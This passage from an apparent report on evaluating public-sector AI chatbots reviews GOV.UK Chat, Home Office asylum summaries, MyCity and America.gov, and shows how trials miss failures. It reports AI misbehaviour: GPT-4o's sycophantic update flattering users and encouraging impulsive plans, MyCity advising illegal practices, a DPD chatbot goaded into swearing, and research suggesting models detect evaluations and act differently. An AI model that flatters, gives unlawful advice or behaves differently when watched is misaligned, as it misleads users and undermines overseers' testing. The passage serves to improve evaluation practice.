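If the 508 attempts were a random sample of future attacks, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the true success rate at about 0.6%. That assumption is generous, because most people in the pilots were there to ask about tax or benefits, and a public release attracts more determined attackers. It is also unclear how GDS counted the attempts. If it counted those that its filters flagged, the total would omit any attack that got past both filters. The best check would be for people to read a random sample of conversations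 that neither filter had flagged. GDS did review many answers for quality, which would have caught a common failure but could easily have missed a rare one.

GDS makes a more modest claim elsewhere. It had specialists, including the government's AI Security Institute, test the chatbot, and reports that they found it resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee to stop every attack.

Strict filters can also block useful answers. After the release, a writer for Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. The chatbot refused twice, then replied on the third attempt that its answer did not meet the content guidelines, which the writer took to mean that the answer might be unclear, misleading or a form of professional advice. Rewording the question did not help. GDS might reasonably class this as a request for advice, which is outside the scope, and the refusals would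 then not lower the 88% answer rate. But GOV.UK has plenty of guidance on inheritance tax, and a partial answer with links would have been more useful than four refusals.

### Singapore's public test

Singapore, by contrast, seems to limit what its chatbot does more than who can use it. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reported on 21 August that the government was testing a chatbot that would not replace helplines or officers who speak to the public. The chatbot appears to be Chat.Gov.SG, which SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* describes as a guide to government schemes for people who don't know which agency to approach. The trial seems to be open to anyone, but the chatbot does not decide whether someone is eligible for help and cannot submit an application.

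An open trial attracts a wider range of people than a waiting list on business pages, but its organisers have less control over how quickly it grows and may soon have more conversations than staff can read.

The two governments also handle language differently. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat offers no translation because the government cannot yet guarantee that translations would be accurate. Singapore, which has four official languages, warns users that its chatbot may not translate official terms perfectly, which suggests it answers in more than one language. The British choice avoids translation errors but leaves out people who read little English. Singapore's choice helps more people, but its graders would need to check answers in each language separately. Singapore does not seem to have published any results yet.

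### Release and the months since

GDS does not seem to have published a pass mark that the chatbot had to reach before release. It evaluated the data at the end of each phase to decide what to do next. After the 2023 trial, it said that answers had not reached "the highest level of accuracy demanded for a site like GOV.UK". When it announced the release in March 2026, it described 90% as in line with industry benchmarks and higher than widely used consumer chatbots achieve on government questions. That is a different standard, and a chatbot could meet it without being accurate enough for a government service.

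In the seven weeks before the official launch, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the app pilot, without giving figures. If accuracy was still 90% and every question received an answer, about 1,500 answers did not meet the accuracy standard.

People asked the chatbot roughly two questions each, compared with about four among the app pilot's volunteers, although they had almost twice as long. Volunteers who install a test version of an app probably explore it more than people who open it with one question in mind. Few app users tried the chatbot at first. Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users in May, so roughly 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot by then.

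Outside tests are the best public evidence of GOV.UK Chat's accuracy since its release, but they are small. LITRG asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions. It correctly explained when someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return, but it said that no capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. Tax is sometimes due in that case, because the law generally treats the gift as a sale at market value. LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90%, but acknowledged that its own sample was much smaller than the government's.

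Both findings could be right. If a third of questions were about tax, and the chatbot answered 80% of those and 95% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy would be 90%. GDS could settle this by publishing accuracy for each topic. Tax should come first, since it was among the most popular subjects after the release and mistakes about it can be expensive.

Which? found similarly mixed results. The chatbot gave a detailed and useful answer about new rules for reporting income digitally. On rental income, it correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the registration deadline, but did not mention that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses. GDS's assessors might well have marked that answer as inaccurate, even though everything in it was true.

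People who act on a wrong answer usually bear the consequences. The UK government's *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025) make users responsible for checking answers. Which? explains that users who rely on a wrong answer still owe any unpaid tax and could face a penalty, which they are unlikely to avoid by blaming the chatbot, because the app repeatedly tells them to check. LITRG suggests keeping screenshots. The government's announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support with new AI tool*, nevertheless promised "instant, clear and reliable answers". Users who read that may be less inclined to open the links to check an answer.

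By July, the app had more than 600,000 downloads. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026) reported only that "thousands" of people were using the chatbot, and gave no new figures for accuracy or satisfaction. In August, GDS added that users had found the chatbot more capable than they expected a government chatbot to be. That is encouraging, but people who think highly of the chatbot may also ask it questions it cannot answer well. GDS says it is trying not to overstate what the chatbot can do.

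The next priority for GOV.UK Chat is to help people ask their first question, especially those with little or no experience of AI. Few such people are likely to have installed a test version of an iPhone app, so the 90% accuracy rate in the app pilot is a weak guide to how often they will get an accurate answer.

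## What happened after launch, and how well trials had predicted it

There are no accuracy figures for GOV.UK Chat from after its release. The Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims in the UK, uses a tool that summarises asylum interviews for staff, and there are figures from both its pilot and its wider use. Applicants never see the summaries, but an error in one could affect whether they get asylum.

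### The Home Office's pilot

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to more than 50 pages. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns it into a short document that helps caseworkers understand or recall the claim, which they still decide themselves.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot with two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked as usual. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

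Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or leaving something out, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. With the remaining summaries, caseworkers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

The screening protected applicants, which was sensible in a first trial on real claims. But it also removed the summaries that could have shown whether caseworkers notice errors. The finding that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions applies only to summaries a specialist had approved.

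The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 caseworkers after the second phase. None felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because caseworkers would not have known if they had missed a fact that the summary left out. The survey was also small, with 26 usable responses, so the 23% of users who were not fully confident in the summaries were probably six people.

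The rejected summaries would have been a good source of planted errors. If the 334 logged cases were all the cases with approved summaries, the specialists rejected about 33 summaries. The Home Office could have attached the rejected summaries to closed cases, asked caseworkers to set out the basis of each claim, and counted how many of the errors appeared in their notes.

The Home Office had chosen the two offices because they were available, and it cautioned that they might not represent the others. It recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages, and running a full evaluation afterwards.

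### The live checks

The tool went into general use in April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that specialists have since checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. That is a failure rate of 22% (95% interval 17% to 28%). The other 19 are unexplained. Leaving them out raises the rate to 24%, and counting them as failures raises it to 32%.

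The figures come from a campaign by a digital rights organisation that opposes the use of AI in immigration decisions. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) states in its summary that the error rate is higher in live use than in the pilot. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the group's figure as 22% of 203, which matches Illingworth's count.

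Summaries that fail or raise concerns go to a second review. Specialists reviewed 56 again, and 30 failed, which is 15% of the original sample. If the second review is more careful, 15% is the better estimate, with an interval of 11% to 20%.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live checks, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Technical specialists | Subject-matter experts |
| How many | Every summary | 203 |
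| What counted as a failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a score of 2 or below for factual consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% at both |

The marking standard therefore seems to have changed. The live checkers also score whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low score on this alone cannot fail a summary. The new standard seems more lenient about omissions, which would make the higher failure rate more worrying. But summaries can now also fail for being "not useful", and experts in asylum cases may notice problems that technical specialists missed.

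Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 9% to 22%. If the pilot produced about 367 summaries, its own interval was roughly 6% to 12%. The second-review figure of 15% is harder to distinguish from the pilot's 9%. It is also unclear how the Home Office chose the 203. If it picked difficult cases, the rate for all summaries could be lower.

Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 summaries specialists checked were only 0.3% of the total. The estimate is based on about 70,000 cases in four months, and the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If it produced 20,000, the share would be 1%. But the precision of the failure rate depends mainly on the number checked, not the share, and 203 is enough to show a serious problem if the sample was random.

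Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. Even if the tool produced only 10,000 summaries and 15% of them were poor, staff would have received 1,500 poor summaries and reported about one in 200. Some caseworkers may have corrected the errors without reporting them. Others probably missed them, and the pilot's design leaves no way to tell how many did.

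### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office does not seem to have responded publicly to the October figures. When an MP asked earlier how it would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, replied in the written answer *Asylum* that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. The answer mentions quality checks and feedback but no screening of summaries. A week before the launch, Norris had cited the pilot's 9% when asked about error rates.

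Illingworth argues that the promised time saving undermines this defence, because the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript. The average review time fell from about 72 minutes to 49, according to the pilot's figures. A caseworker who knows the outline of a claim may be able to read the whole transcript faster, so the saving does not prove that anyone skipped pages, but it is a good reason for the Home Office to measure how much caseworkers read. Lawyers whom Open Rights Group consulted saw "a significant risk" that caseworkers who relied on summaries would overlook relevant facts, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

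The ministry responded to that legal opinion by saying that AI would support caseworkers and would not decide claims (the response is reproduced in Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*). The tool is designed that way, but its summaries can still influence caseworkers' decisions.

Applicants would be the best people to spot a mistake, but Norris confirmed that they receive no details of the tools that staff use on their claims. Outside researchers have limited access too. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold further details about the evaluation of its pilots.

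There is even less evidence from live use of a second tool, which searches policy documents about applicants' home countries. In April 2026 Norris said experts were still testing it, but Electronic Immigration Network reports that testing had stopped by August.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. It also notes that monthly asylum decisions fell by about 42% from the same period in 2025, while the time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These figures show that saving 23 minutes on one task does not guarantee a faster asylum system. The tools may not have caused the slowdown, since changes in staffing or policy could explain it.

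### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

The Home Office removed bad outputs from its pilot. OpenAI kept them in its test of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, but asked users the wrong question.

OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

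The company described its testing in a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Before the launch, it had run automatic tests and safety checks, given the new version to a small share of users, and asked experienced staff to talk to it. The automatic tests looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

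Testing with more users would not have helped, because many people like a model that agrees with them. It would have measured their approval more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake. The company also thinks it caused part of the problem by training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' approval therefore influenced both how the model behaved and whether OpenAI judged it ready.

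A small scripted test could have caught the change. Testers could have described bad plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each endorsed them. If the rate had risen from 10% to 30%, testing each version on about 60 different plans would have given an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The experts' doubts were too vague to show what was wrong, but they were a good reason to run such a test before launch.

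### MyCity and the meaning of "beta"

New York City opened its MyCity chatbot to business owners in October 2023 as a beta, meaning an unfinished product that users help to test. Anyone could use it, and nobody checked its answers before users saw them, so calling it a beta did little to limit the harm.

In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in New York. The mayor, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online and argued that new technology has to be put into real use before its problems can be fixed. The city strengthened the warnings on the page. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot unusable and said he planned to shut it down.

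The city does not seem to have published any pre-launch accuracy tests. Scripted questions would very probably have exposed these faults, because tips and housing vouchers are obvious subjects for a chatbot that advises employers and landlords, and the law on both is clear. If the chatbot got one in five such questions wrong, a set of 20 would have had about a 1% chance of producing no wrong answers. A volunteer trial would have been less useful, since a landlord who asked about vouchers might well have believed a wrong answer.

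### America.gov's first two days

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for information about the federal government, on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot contradicted several of the president's claims on its first day. Asked about fraud in the 2020 election, it said that official assessments had not found enough fraud to change the outcome. Asked the same question the next day, it said that it did not comment on past elections. It continued to contradict the president's claims about inflation.

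The first answer was correct, so a test for factual errors would have passed it. The change made the chatbot less informative. It is unclear whether the administration ordered the change, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the service. Models can answer the same question differently by chance, but the second reply reads like the result of a new instruction or filter.

No pre-launch testing seems to be public. Asking the chatbot a scripted list of political questions would have shown the owners how it would answer. They could then have decided before launch which subjects it should cover, although the test could not have settled what they ought to want.

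Gounder (2026), an outside tester, put 37 questions to the chatbot for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* and published the results the day after the launch. She found both right and wrong answers, but some of those results may have gone out of date almost immediately if the White House was already changing the system. Anyone who tests a public chatbot should record the date and time of every answer and repeat some of the questions later.

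### Why results change after a trial

Some of the drop in performance after a trial is statistical. Suppose many councils test chatbots whose true accuracy is 88%, and each launches its chatbot only if it gets at least 90 out of 100 questions right. About a third of the chatbots will pass by luck, with an average score of 91.5%. After launch, their accuracy will appear to fall to 88%, although the chatbots haven't changed. A council can get an unbiased estimate by testing its chatbot on a fresh set of questions after it passes.

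Results can also really change after launch, because new users bring different questions and may be less skilled or less careful than the people in the trial. The Home Office's pilot covered two offices, and a national rollout brings in other caseworkers, as well as kinds of claim that those two offices may rarely have seen.

Removing screening can have a larger effect. If the Home Office's specialists caught nine in ten bad summaries, about 1% of the summaries caseworkers received in the pilot were bad, and without screening 10% would have been. The live checks cannot show whether the tool itself got worse, because the markers and the marking standard also changed.

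Suppliers also replace their models. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Open Rights Group reports that both Home Office tools use GPT-4o, but the ministry has not published the exact version or the instructions it gives the model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tool that went into use in 2026 was the one staff tried in 2024.

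A launch also greatly increases the number of conversations, so failures too rare to appear in a trial start to happen. If 500 million people have one conversation each, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will happen about 500 times.

Hostile users add failures that follow no fixed rate, because they look for weaknesses and share what they find. In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was, then posted the conversation online. DPD blamed an update from the day before and switched off the AI part of the service. An attack that works on one occasion in 10,000 might look negligible in a trial, but thousands of people can use it once somebody publishes the wording.

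Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. More recent models may well do better.

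A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic found some evidence in 2025 that it does. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed on recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is a bigger concern for a system that can spend money or change records than for one that answers questions about bins. The best protection is to test with real messages, for example in a silent trial, because invented ones often contain clues such as implausible names or an unusually neat dilemma.

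### Learning from a gradual release

Since trials miss so much, some developers prefer to release a product gradually. They might give it to 1% of users, watch for problems, and increase the share if all goes well. This lets them learn from real questions and attacks, and keep learning after the model changes. Users also get the benefits sooner. If a chatbot could give 45,000 correct answers a month to people who would otherwise wait on the phone, each month of testing before release leaves those people waiting.

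Adams's defence of MyCity was a version of this argument, and it is partly right, because no scripted test would have contained every question that New York's businesses ask. But The Markup found errors that the city's own lawyers could have found in an afternoon, and the city instead used the public to discover them.

Critics object that members of the public have not agreed to be testers, and that the people harmed may not be users. If an employer follows a chatbot's advice and takes some of a waiter's tips, the waiter may never learn where the advice came from. An organisation that skips testing saves money and passes the risk on to people like the waiter.

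Gradual release also limits harm less than it might seem. Suppose a council's chatbot would answer 50,000 questions a month with a full release, one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and residents report one dangerous answer in 20. On average, the chatbot will give 20 dangerous answers by the time somebody reports one, whether the council releases it to everybody or to 5% of residents. The first report arrives after about 12 days with a full release and after about eight months with a 5% release.

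The smaller release does help after the alarm. If staff need a week to fix the fault, a full release produces about 12 more dangerous answers in that time, while a 5% release usually produces one or none. To reduce the harm before the alarm, the council has to find more of the dangerous answers itself. When released to 5% of residents, the chatbot gives 2,500 answers a month. If staff read 1,000 of them and recognise every dangerous one, they will find the first after an average of 2.5 dangerous answers instead of 20.

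| Release | Dangerous answers up to the first one found | Average time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody, relying on reports | 20 | 12 days |
| 5% of residents, relying on reports | 20 | 8 months |
| 5% of residents, staff read 40% of answers | 2.5 | 1 month |

Monitoring therefore works best for faults that users can recognise and the organisation can undo. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to many people, and OpenAI reversed the update within days, though some users may already have acted on the chatbot's encouragement. Errors in asylum summaries are much harder to catch this way, because the applicant cannot see them and the caseworker may not know that anything is missing. With a tool like that, the organisation should do most of its learning before release and check a large random sample of its outputs afterwards.

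Monitoring also needs a rule for acting on the results. MyCity stayed online for almost two years after journalists showed that it gave illegal advice. The Home Office recommended monitoring in its evaluation, and its specialists later found a high failure rate, but it does not seem to have published a rate at which it would suspend the tool. A council could decide before launch to return its chatbot to human review if the failure rate reaches 5% in any monthly sample of 300.

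### Testing again after each change

An organisation that changes its system needs to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. The most efficient way to find out is to give both versions the same questions and look only at those where their results differ.

Suppose a council tests its old chatbot and a new version on the same 300 questions. The old one gets 270 right and the new one gets 258. The new version fails 18 questions that the old one got right, and gets right 6 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 24 differences would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen only about 2% of the time. The new version is therefore probably worse. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. If the council treated the results as two separate samples instead, it could easily attribute the four-point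 drop to chance.

Staff should also read the 18 new failures. If 15 of them concern bank holidays, the council may be able to fix one page and test again. If two concern asbestos, it should keep the old version even if the new one scores higher overall.

Frequent tests produce false alarms. If a council tests an unchanged chatbot every month and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. After an alarm, the council can repeat the comparison on a second set of questions before withdrawing anything, unless the failures are dangerous.

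How much of the trial to repeat depends on the change. After a correction to one web page, staff might rerun the questions on that subject and a random selection of others. After a switch to a new model, they should rerun the whole scripted set, including conversations and attacks, and then try the model with a small share of residents for a few weeks. If the new model writes more persuasively, the council should also repeat the test with planted errors, because volunteers who caught the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's. The council should ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model so that it can choose when to change. If the supplier refuses, a short daily test can at least show that something has changed.

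The test questions should change slowly. Staff should add questions the model gets wrong in live use, as Alaska's courts did when they added questions AVA had got wrong to their short test. Staff should also keep enough old questions to compare versions. They need to keep the marking standard the same, or re-mark some old answers whenever it changes.

If the Home Office has kept the summaries from 2024, including those that specialists rejected, it could still mix them with summaries from 2026 and have the same experts mark them all without knowing which year each came from. This would show how much of the rise from 9% to 22% came from the change in marking. It could also run the 2024 transcripts through the current tool to see whether the tool has become better or worse on the same interviews.
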